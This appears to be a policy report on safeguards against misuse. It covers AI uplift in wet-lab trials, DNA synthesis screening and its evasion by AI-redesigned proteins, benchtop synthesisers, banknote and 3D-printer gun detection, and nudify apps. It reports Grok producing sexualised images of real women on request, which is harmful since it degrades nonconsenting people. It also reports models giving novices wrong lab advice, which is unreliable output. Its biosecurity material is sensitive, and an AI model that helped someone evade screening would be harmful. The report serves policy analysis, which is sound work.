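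Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that this comparison could have detected only a very large effect. Even if the models had doubled the completion rate, with about ten people finishing in one group and five in the other, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

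The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. But the model group also did better on other measures. In the task of growing cells, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

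These results are much less alarming than the models' test scores. According to a post that one of the trial's organisers wrote for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The usual explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain only by doing laboratory work.

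In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found another explanation, which is that the models had frequently given wrong advice, including about which materials to order. This makes the trial less reassuring, because a newer model can correct bad advice but not a novice's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, but they did not test whether novices who follow that advice succeed more often. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the 2026 models.

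The developers' own assessments don't fill that gap. In November 2026 OpenAI published 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. GPT-6 Astra did better on them than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still fell short in places. The tasks test whether a model can interpret an experiment, which is only part of helping a novice carry one out.

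In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require DNA screening. The letter, which Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted to the White House, warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". This was an opinion, and the AI executives were asking for rules on an industry other than their own. However, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American DNA manufacturers, who would have to follow the rules, also signed the letter.

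The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help. Those of 2026 probably give more, but nobody has measured how much.

### How a supplier checks an order

Jason Gammack, an industry executive, describes the process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", the company investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order something that the company would refuse to sell to an unknown individual.

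Screening is workable because relatively few companies make DNA to order, and each sees what the customer wants before making it. Model developers have to judge requests from hundreds of millions of users, many of them anonymous, while DNA suppliers at least have a delivery address for each order. Suppliers also have reputations and large customers to lose. Some of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which introduced common screening rules in 2009, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025).

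Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away a sale. Under a voluntary system, a company that skips screening can therefore win business from one that screens, and a misuser may need only one careless supplier.

How good would screening have to be? Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity work. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a particular dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random would stop it with a probability of

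0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Now suppose that AI multiplies the number of people who could manage every other step by *k*, and that screening stops a share *s* of them. The number who get through changes by a factor of *k* × (1 − *s*), so screening cancels the effect of AI when

*s* = 1 − 1/*k*.

Screening would have to stop 29 per cent of dangerous orders if *k* were 1.4, 62 per cent if it were 2.6 (near the top of the trial's interval), and 90 per cent if it were 10. Screening that stopped 72 per cent of dangerous orders could offset an increase of about 3.6-fold. The comparison with the trial is rough because the trial measured success at single tasks, not the number of people able to complete all of them.

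The calculation also assumes that each person places an order only once. If someone placed the same order with three suppliers chosen at random, and the suppliers shared no information, the chance that all three would stop it would be 0.72³, or 37 per cent. Reporting a suspicious order to the authorities is therefore about as important as refusing it, because a refused customer who expects a police investigation has a reason not to try again. Monrad and colleagues also want suppliers and governments to avoid revealing which companies might let an order through.

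Suppliers also have to keep improving their screening software. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised the corresponding DNA. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and the makers released updates that caught most but not all of the redesigned sequences. DNA screening has an advantage over safeguards in open-weight models because once suppliers install such an update, it applies to every later order.

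### Who has to screen

Screening in the United States has been voluntary for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from the government's first guidance in 2010 to a revision in 2023. An April 2024 framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, then required anyone with federal funding for life sciences research to buy from suppliers that screened.

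In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, and suppliers then waited a year and a half for the result. A stricter part of the old framework, due to apply from 13 October 2026, would have required suppliers to look for sequences with a dangerous function, even if they didn't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

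The replacement came on 5 November 2026, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarizes its main terms. Researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers and pass every order above a minimum length through a screening program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. The government will phase the policy in by October 2027.

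The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. Few universities would risk that to save money on DNA, so the policy should work well for the people it covers. But it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, including novices with no institution, who are the people AI is most likely to help. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

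*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports comments from specialists quoted in *Science*, who welcomed the policy but found other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the minimum length for screening because someone planning misuse could split an order among several suppliers. Monrad and colleagues likewise say that screening only gene-length orders is no longer a sufficient safeguard, and they are supporting work on screening shorter ones. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but noted that NIST has much to do in little time and may not get the funding.

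Congress could extend the screening duty to all suppliers. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the bill would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers and would include audits. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, went to committee in August. NTI wants the new Congress to combine the two bills early in 2027, which would require reintroducing them.

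British guidance from 2024 recommends that suppliers screen orders but does not require it. In autumn 2026 the British government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, but the lab does research and does not regulate DNA sales. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening across the European Union. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the act before it becomes law.

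| Measure | Who must comply | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| US framework, April 2024 | Researchers with federal life sciences funding | Condition of funding; replaced in November 2026 |
| US policy, November 2026 | Researchers with federal life sciences funding | Condition of funding; fully in force in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | All suppliers to US customers | Bill |
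| UK guidance, 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers in the EU | Proposal |

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American conditions for market access could still spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. This seems plausible for large exporters, but it would not affect foreign suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

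### Machines in the buyer's laboratory

Supplier screening depends on customers having to order their DNA from someone else. A benchtop synthesiser removes that need by making DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Researchers like these machines because they don't have to wait for a delivery. But the manufacturer sees only the sale of the machine, and the owner can then make sequences that no supplier has checked. As the machines become cheaper and more capable, the places where someone could make dangerous DNA expand from a limited set of companies to every laboratory that owns one.

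A government could require a licence to own a DNA synthesiser. The manufacturer would check the buyer before the sale, and the owner would need permission to resell the machine, much as a controlled AI chip may need a new export licence when it changes hands. This would keep machines away from people with no legitimate use for them, and officials would know where to look after an incident. Licensing would not reveal what a licensed laboratory makes, and a malicious employee or an intruder could use the machine as easily as anyone else there.

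Built-in screening deals with that problem by making the machine send each sequence to a screening program and wait for permission before starting the job. The 2024 framework already said manufacturers should build in such a check, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Under the firmer November policy, a machine sold to federally funded researchers must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

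The offline exception exists because some laboratories don't want to send confidential designs to an outside server, and none wants its work to stop when the internet connection fails. But if the check runs inside the machine, the manufacturer has to keep its database up to date, and the owner has unlimited time to tamper with the check. Hosted and open-weight AI models differ in a similar way. A synthesiser is easier to secure than an open-weight model in one respect, because nobody can copy an altered machine as they would a file of weights. Another misuser would have to obtain a machine and repeat the alteration, although published instructions would make that easier.

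IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* treats securing these machines as a computer security problem and proposes technical protections against different kinds of attacker. Manufacturers of other equipment have tried similar built-in checks, such as banknote detection in photocopiers.

Machines already in use are harder to deal with. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the November policy applies only to new ones. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require them to. If laboratories retired a tenth of the remaining old machines each year, 59 per cent would still be running after five years. This delay is a reason to require built-in screening while there are still few machines to replace. Monrad and colleagues consider secure synthesisers necessary for their 2030 goals, but know of nobody working on the problem full-time.

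Even complete control of new DNA would leave other ways to make a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall notes that biologists can alter existing DNA in many ways without ordering any. Sentinel Bio has therefore started a programme on other physical inputs and services, such as stocks of live pathogens and companies that do laboratory work for clients. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

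## Banknote detection in copiers and gun detection in 3D printers

A benchtop synthesiser that checked every sequence would be like a colour copier that will not copy banknotes. Many copiers, scanners and image-editing programs have had a check like this for over 20 years. New York and California now want one in 3D printers to stop people printing guns. The two cases suggest when a limit built into a machine is likely to last.

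### How copiers came to recognise banknotes

In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up a study group on the threat to banknotes from colour copiers and scanners, according to the trade publication Currency News. In May 2000 their governors authorised the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which is meant to deter people from using personal computers to counterfeit banknotes. It was ready by March 2004, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004).

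Central banks put a digital watermark in the artwork of their banknotes. Software in the scanner, printer or image program checks for the watermark and won't process an image that contains it. The central banks therefore control both the notes and the technology that recognises them.

The companies adopted the system by agreement. When the public learned in January 2004 that Adobe had put it into Photoshop, an Adobe representative told GCN (2004) that other imaging programs and many digital colour copiers already used it. The central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise the feature. *27 Central Banks Push Anti-Counterfeit Software*, a Slashdot post by securitas, relayed a report that the European Union was drafting a law to make such measures compulsory. But *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS* (2008), a confidential draft agreed with the manufacturers, still described their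 work as voluntary. According to the draft, all the major inkjet makers in the world were taking part and phasing in the measures. The central banks' group had 35 members when it extended its contract for the watermark technology to the end of 2029.

Companies had little reason to refuse the software. The central banks supplied it free of charge, according to the Slashdot post, and few customers choose a scanner for its ability to copy money. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the system does not noticeably affect performance or track users. But some artists and designers complained that it would interfere with lawful pictures of money.

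It is hard to tell how much counterfeiting the system has prevented. The central banks' group says overall levels of counterfeit currency "remain low", but it also calls the system one layer of protection among several. Notes have other security features, and card payments give forgers fewer chances to pass a fake. Because the system doesn't track users, nobody can count the copies it blocks. Separate figures for fakes made on ordinary office equipment and on professional presses would be more useful than overall levels, since the system should mainly reduce the first kind. Even then, the number of fakes made on office equipment could rise while the system was working, because more people owned a good printer.

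### Controls on gun files, kits and sellers

The first 3D-printed gun, the Liberator of 2013, fired a single shot and wasn't durable. *Printing Violence*, a report by the gun-control group Everytown, calls it more of a theoretical threat than a practical one, but says designs have improved considerably since then. Guns made at home usually have no serial number, so the police cannot trace them. Seventeen states now regulate or ban printed guns, according to Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

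Everytown says that police in 20 cities recovered nearly 1,000 per cent more printed guns over five years, as Thubron reported in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*. The percentage does not show how many guns there were or what share of crime guns they made up, and police may also have become better at recognising them. The number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, according to Police1's *N.Y. bill would require 3-D printers to be sold with tech*.

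Governments have tried all four kinds of control. Some states restrict the distribution of design files. California allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly sends gun-making code to most unlicensed people in the state, and New Jersey prohibits distributing such files. The company Defense Distributed challenged New Jersey's law as a restriction on free speech. In 2026 a federal appeals court held that computer code can count as speech but is inherently functional, so whoever claims protection must show that the code expresses ideas. A federal court in Florida used the same reasoning in CTRLPew v. Chiu, a dispute over California's rules, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2026). These courts gave code less protection than an appeals court had given encryption source code in 2000. The rulings make laws restricting design files easier to defend, but they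 don't remove the copies already online.

Some states go further and restrict possession. The NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objected in *Washington* (2026) that the House version of Washington's HB 2320 would bar private individuals from having gun-making files. The legislature passed the bill in March. Colorado dropped a possession offence from its bill, which, according to Thubron, now focuses on people who knowingly print working guns or components.

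Hardware controls have mostly targeted partly finished guns. A 2022 rule from the federal firearms agency treats some kits of gun parts as firearms, so sellers must have a licence, put serial numbers on the kits and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule against a general challenge in Bondi v. VanDerStok (2025). The rule only works when there is a seller to regulate, and someone who prints a part at home hasn't bought a kit. California also bans the sale of printers whose sole or primary function is making guns, but the ban doesn't cover general-purpose printers.

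Liability is weaker than usual because the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. One exception covers companies that knowingly break a law on the sale or marketing of guns, which lets states create some liability through their own laws. California's Firearm Industry Responsibility Act, for example, sets duties for the industry and covers machines marketed or designed for making guns. The federal act probably doesn't protect a company that makes general-purpose printers, since it sells neither guns nor gun parts, but a victim would still have to show why that company was responsible. The person who printed the gun may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

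### The 2026 laws on 3D printers

To print an object, a user loads a digital model into a program called a slicer, which divides it into thin layers and turns them into movement instructions. The printer's firmware, or built-in software, then carries them out. The new laws would require a detection program somewhere in this chain, and the printer could start a job only after the program had screened it for guns and certain gun parts and found none.

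New York acted first, in budget legislation that Governor Hochul signed on 27 May, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul signs bills aimed at improving public safety* (2026). *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives a working group a year to recommend standards. The state then has nine months to issue rules, unless the group decides that blocking is "not technologically feasible". Starting one year after the rules, *Three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) bans sales of printers without the blocking technology. A gun-industry company that breaks the ban would owe $5,000 for each product, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop any other seller. The law also covers machines that carve objects out of solid material. Licensed gunsmiths can get permission to buy unrestricted machines.

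California's AB 2047 became law on 26 September in a much weaker form than its sponsors had proposed. The June 2026 version would have required manufacturers to declare that each model had blocking technology, set civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and made it a crime to disable the technology to make guns. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), contains none of these provisions. It requires the state's Department of Justice to check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, has published a standard for gun-blocking technology. The law requires nothing more unless ASTM's standard shows that the technology is feasible. If ASTM has not published a standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

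| Measure | Status | When its sales ban could start |
|---|---|---|
| New York law | Signed May 2026 | About mid-2029, if each step takes the time allowed |
| California AB 2047 | Signed September 2026 | Mid-2030, if a standard exists by July 2027 and the state takes the full time to write its rules; possibly never |
| Washington HB 2321 | Died in committee, March 2026 | Would have been July 2027 |

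The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) set the most demanding test. It would have required blocking that even "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat. The bill died in committee on 12 March, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026), a day after the separate HB 2320 passed. California's June version, by contrast, forbade the state to demand a perfect success rate.

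### Whether blocking can work

Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, argues that bans on printing guns can be enforced only after someone has broken them, while blocking the print would prevent the gun from being made. It cites cases from the winter before the bill, such as a San Jose teenager arrested with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. The state's police chiefs also supported the bill. Blocking could stop many people like this teenager even if it didn't stop an expert, and that would still save lives.

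Everytown says the detection technology already exists, whereas NRA-ILA's *California* (2026) cites 3D-printing professionals who say it doesn't and cannot. They may be talking about different tasks. A program that recognises a known file, or a close variant of it, seems feasible, and California's June version made that the minimum. New York's law lets the state build a library of gun files for developers to test against, much as DNA suppliers compare orders with databases of known pathogens. Recognising every design that would work as a gun part is much harder. EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) points out that the movement instructions sent to a printer don't indicate what the finished object is for, and many ordinary mechanical parts look like gun parts.

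Even a very accurate program would stop far more harmless jobs than dangerous ones, because so few people print guns. Let *p* be the share of print jobs that are gun parts, *d* the share of those that the program detects, and *f* the share of harmless jobs that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked jobs that really are gun parts is then

*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

No published figures exist for a legally approved system, so suppose that one job in 100,000 is a gun part, and that the program detects 95 per cent of gun parts and wrongly blocks one harmless job in 1,000. If 3 million printers each ran one job a day, the program would block about 28 gun parts and 3,000 harmless jobs daily, so fewer than 1 per cent of the blocked jobs would be gun parts. To raise that share to half, the program would have to wrongly block no more than about one harmless job in 100,000. A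 DNA supplier can call a customer whose order looks suspicious, but the printer laws describe an automatic refusal.

False alarms would be most serious for businesses. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Firearms* (2026) lists several aerospace companies among the bill's opponents, along with the American Civil Liberties Union and the repair company iFixit. An earlier version exempted printers sold only to engineering firms, but that exemption was dropped before the bill passed, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). The final law exempts only printers used to make film and stage props, although the Department of Justice may exempt others.

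The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is more worried about who would control the printer. One method in the June version would have made a printer accept instructions only from a single approved program. The EFF argues that manufacturers could then charge more for that program, collect data on what people print or neglect its security. Many printers can run open-source firmware such as Marlin or Klipper, which owners can change, so a manufacturer can't easily guarantee that a check will stay in place. The states will have to restrict open firmware or accept a large gap in the rule. Adafruit, an electronics company, has asked legislators to exempt open-source firmware and punish intentional illegal manufacture instead, according to 3D Printing Industry.

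Constitutional objections look weaker, at least to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It saw little conflict with the right to bear arms because the bill regulates the sale of machines rather than guns. The committee was less sure about free speech, because courts still disagree about when code is protected and the bill would put a limiting device in machines that have many lawful uses.

### Why the banknote limit has lasted

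The two cases differ most in what the machine has to recognise. A central bank puts the same mark on every note of a given design so that software can find it. Gun parts have no such mark, their shapes can vary, and designers of printable guns have no wish to make detection easier.

The number of manufacturers seems to matter less. In July 2026 a group of prosecutors asked three large printer makers, Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, to adopt blocking technology voluntarily, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026). Agreement from a few big companies could cover many new consumer printers, as it did with inkjets. But gun blocking would cost these companies more than banknote detection cost Adobe, because their customers would notice the false alarms and might buy from a competitor. A legal duty would apply equally to every seller in the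 state. New York and California are also big enough markets that manufacturers might build the technology into all their printers.

The central banks also benefited because old equipment gradually wears out, so a measure that manufacturers phase in eventually reaches most users. Any gun-blocking rule would take effect with millions of printers already in homes and workshops, and California's law exempts existing machines, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*.

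The central banks also had a working detector before they asked most companies to install it. New York and California passed their laws first, and made them conditional on someone showing that gun detection is feasible. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the limit may never take effect.

These two precedents suggest, but don't prove, that a software limit lasts longer when its target is fixed and easy to recognise, when users can't readily change the software, and when mistakes are rare or do little harm. The provider of a hosted AI model controls the software, but dangerous requests vary as much as gun parts do, and Fable 5's new classifier also caused false alarms. Open-weight models have a further weakness, because users can change them as they can change open printer firmware.

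## Apps that make fake nude images

Making a convincing fake nude picture of a real person used to take someone skilled with image-editing software hours, but now it takes only a photograph and an app. "Nudify" tools use image-generating AI to produce a naked or sexual picture of whoever is in the photograph. Laws against these tools came after the websites offering them were receiving tens of millions of visitors a month, whereas New York and California are trying to put gun detection into 3D printers while most homes still don't have a printer.

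Making a fake nude image now takes almost no skill or money. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025) describes research on these apps by Kaylee Williams of Columbia University. The apps required no skill and often needed only one picture of a face, and 26 of the 29 offered a free trial or a free tier. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that works on online abuse and extremism, found paid images for as little as $1.

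### Users and revenue

Counts of users depend heavily on which sites researchers include. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that 24 million people visited 34 such services in September 2023, as Murphy (2023) reported in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*. ISD identified 181 websites in March 2026 and put their combined traffic at just over 40 million unique visitors a month. Its researchers found the sites through search engines and links on social media, checked each by hand, and used SimilarWeb's estimates of visitor numbers.

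The rise from 24 to 40 million does not measure growth, because ISD covered more than five times as many sites. ISD also included general image editors and face-swapping tools that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors surely had harmless purposes. Somebody who visits three sites counts three times. But ISD had no traffic data for 21 of the sites and could not observe private groups or software run on people's own computers. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) is a better guide to the trend, and reports that ten leading sites received over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier.

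Revenue is harder to estimate because the operators hide it. Briefly's *AI 'Nudify' Websites Are Raking in Millions of Dollars* summarises a 2025 analysis of 85 sites, which had about 18.5 million visitors a month and may have earned up to $36 million a year. That is at most about 16 cents per visitor per month, so most visitors must pay nothing. One large site claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions to people who referred customers, at up to 40 per cent of what those customers spent. If true, this implies at least $6.5 million in sales, but Graphika could not verify the claim for its report *Don't Look at This Photograph*.

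### The people in the pictures

Most victims in earlier studies were famous women. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual fakes from the anonymous forum 4chan and found that 55.8 per cent of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in previous research. Part of the difference may be that earlier studies examined dedicated websites and model repositories, where a model of a famous face has many potential users, while people on 4chan ask for pictures of whomever they like.

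ISD's sample of posts suggests that many targets are people the user knows. Some posters asked for fake nudes of girlfriends, former partners, sisters or cousins, and one wanted pictures of a teacher to endanger her job. ISD concludes that many requests are as much about humiliating or controlling the woman as about sex. All 29 of the apps in Williams's study could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could make them of men. Politicians are also frequent targets. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) cites a German study that linked fifty members of the European Parliament to fake pornography.

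### App stores

Apple and Google both ban nudify apps, so the difficulty is enforcement. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a watchdog group, found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). TTP had searched for words such as "nudify" and tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of clothed women. Apple removed 28 and later restored two after their developers changed them, according to Arora's *AI “Nudify” apps are still slipping through Google and Apple’s app stores* (2026). People had downloaded the apps more than 700 million times, and they had earned about $117 million, of which the stores take a share. Many of those downloads were probably for ordinary picture editing.

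In April, Campaign for Accountability reported that the stores' search suggestions and advertisements were steering people towards nudify apps. Business Today's *Banned but booming* (2026) reports that 18 of the 46 apps TTP's searches found in the App Store could make women appear nude or scantily dressed, as could 20 of the 49 found on Google Play. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. ISD's own searches of both stores found nudify apps in March but none in June, so the repeated publicity seems to have had an effect.

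Some developers had meanwhile found ways to evade app review. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites, exposed in November 2026, that posed as pet-photo editors, language tutors or workout coaches. They showed their sexual features only to some users, so a reviewer might see a harmless product. In September, the European non-profit AI Forensics found 27 of the apps on Google Play, with over 350,000 downloads in total. Google had removed most of them before journalists asked, and Apple removed 19 apps afterwards.

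These downloads are a tiny fraction of the 700 million in TTP's January study, though the comparison is loose because the earlier apps often had other uses. But a developer who has to hide an app's purpose from the store's reviewers also hides it from most people who would search for it, and has to pay for advertising to reach them.

### Advertising and search

That advertising often ran on Facebook and Instagram, although their owner, Meta, forbids it. In June 2025 Meta announced new technology to detect ads for nudify tools. It also sued Joy Timeline, a Hong Kong company, to stop it advertising a group of such apps. By then, researchers and journalists had found more than 10,000 of these ads. *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown* (americansunlight, 2025) reported over 4,000 more since the announcement, and Indicator's count for 2025 passed 25,000. After the disguised network came to light in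 November 2026, Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages. A lawsuit against one company can do little when advertisers open accounts on that scale.

European law requires Meta to disclose who pays for an advertisement, but Meta let advertisers enter meaningless strings such as "111" as their names. In Singapore and Taiwan, it published accurate advertiser names for the same apps. Meta could probably have checked its European advertisers too, which would have made it harder for banned ones to return.

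Advertisements still account for a small share of direct traffic. The table shows how people reached the ten busiest sites in ISD's study between December 2025 and February 2026, when the sites received 161 million visits.

| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed the address or used a bookmark | 84.5 million | 52% | Hosts and domain registrars |
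| Search results | 40.3 million | 25% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16% | Those websites, and search engines that rank them |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 4% | Social networks |
| Display advertisements | 4.4 million | 3% | Advertising networks |

Stopping every advertisement and social media link would have directly prevented only about 6 per cent of these visits. The full effect would be larger, since some people who typed in an address must have learned it from an advertisement. Search engines have more influence. ISD found nudify tools, or articles recommending them, on the first page of results at Google, Bing and Yahoo. Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were among six that refused to list such tools, so both companies already object to helping people find them. It is easier for a chatbot to refuse a question than for a search engine to filter pages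 that other people keep writing, but search companies seem well able to demote the best-known sites and articles.

### Hosts, payments and model repositories

More than half of visits come from people who already have the address, and only the few businesses that keep these sites running can stop those visits. ISD found that Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, served 104 of the 181 sites, and Vercel, a hosting company, served another 28. In the 2025 analysis, 54 of the 85 sites let users sign in with a Google account. ISD has no evidence that these companies know what their customers are doing. It also found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator, and an operator with several domains can stay in business after losing one. Takedowns therefore achieve little unless hosts, registrars and login services act together and keep doing so. Losing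 Google login, for example, would inconvenience users, but a site could ask for an email address instead.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 sites that had received over 200 million visits in six months. His office says that by mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator had agreed to pay a penalty and leave the business. ISD still found 181 such sites in March 2026. International Business Times reports that San Francisco has since tried to force Apple and Google to remove dozens of nudify apps.

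Operators outside a government's reach can ignore its rules. British law has required pornographic sites to check their users' ages since July 2025. ISD could open 163 nudify sites from Britain, and two of them checked ages. It identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None operated from a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership.

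Payment companies can reach operators that a court can't, because sellers everywhere want to be paid. ISD found references to Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, though a logo does not prove that the company handles the money. ISD examined payments on 28 sites in detail and found that some "pay by card" buttons led to cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes the purchase harder for a bank to recognise. At least four of the 28 accepted the messaging service Telegram's own currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores, so both companies indirectly process payments for a product they ban.

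Card companies had more influence over Civitai, a repository where people share image-generating models, because it had a large legitimate business to protect. ISD cites research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate real people since late 2022, most of them on repositories like it. In May 2025 Civitai's card processor stopped serving it, and that same month Civitai banned content depicting real people, saying that prospective payment partners required the change. By July the news site 404 Media had found that users had uploaded copies of over 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face.

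### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, was a different kind of target because its owner was a large, identifiable company that controlled the servers. Around the end of December 2025, many X users began replying to photographs women had posted and asking Grok to undress the women or put them in transparent bikinis. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly in the same conversation, where the women and their followers could see them.

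ISD counted more than 428,000 public posts between November 2025 and the start of April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most dated from the two weeks or so before 11 January. Grok did not necessarily fulfil all of these requests. According to Entrevue, Grok helped to generate millions of sexual images, including some of children.

xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. A payment record may make an abuser easier to trace, but the change also meant that xAI was charging for a feature people were using for abuse. On 14 January it added safeguards against undressing people. By late March, Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling these requests, and their number had fallen to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Publicity had probably inflated the January figure, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. ISD could still find sexualised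 images from December on X in late March. The safeguards had prevented new images without removing the old ones.

The British regulators Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office opened parallel investigations, and the European Commission opened its own. Some governments restricted access, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). xAI had added its main safeguards before any of these investigations could end in a penalty. Public anger and the prospect of penalties were apparently enough to make xAI act, but they would not have been enough for an anonymous operator in the Seychelles.

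### Making, sharing, hosting and supplying

Laws on fake nudes cover four acts: making the image, sharing it, hosting it on a platform, and supplying the tool used to make it. The United States, the European Union and Britain have chosen different combinations of these acts to regulate.

| | United States (Take It Down Act) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image of an adult | Not covered | AI Act bans professional use of AI for this; private use left to national law | Offence since February 2026, as is asking someone else to make one |
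| Sharing it | Crime since May 2025 | Member states must make this a crime by June 2027 | Offence |
| Hosting it | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request, since May 2026 | Platforms must act on reports, with no fixed deadline | Removal duties, with a 48-hour deadline in a 2026 act |
| Supplying the tool | Not covered | Banned since 2 December 2026 | Offence in the 2026 act |

Separate and stricter laws cover sexual images of children.

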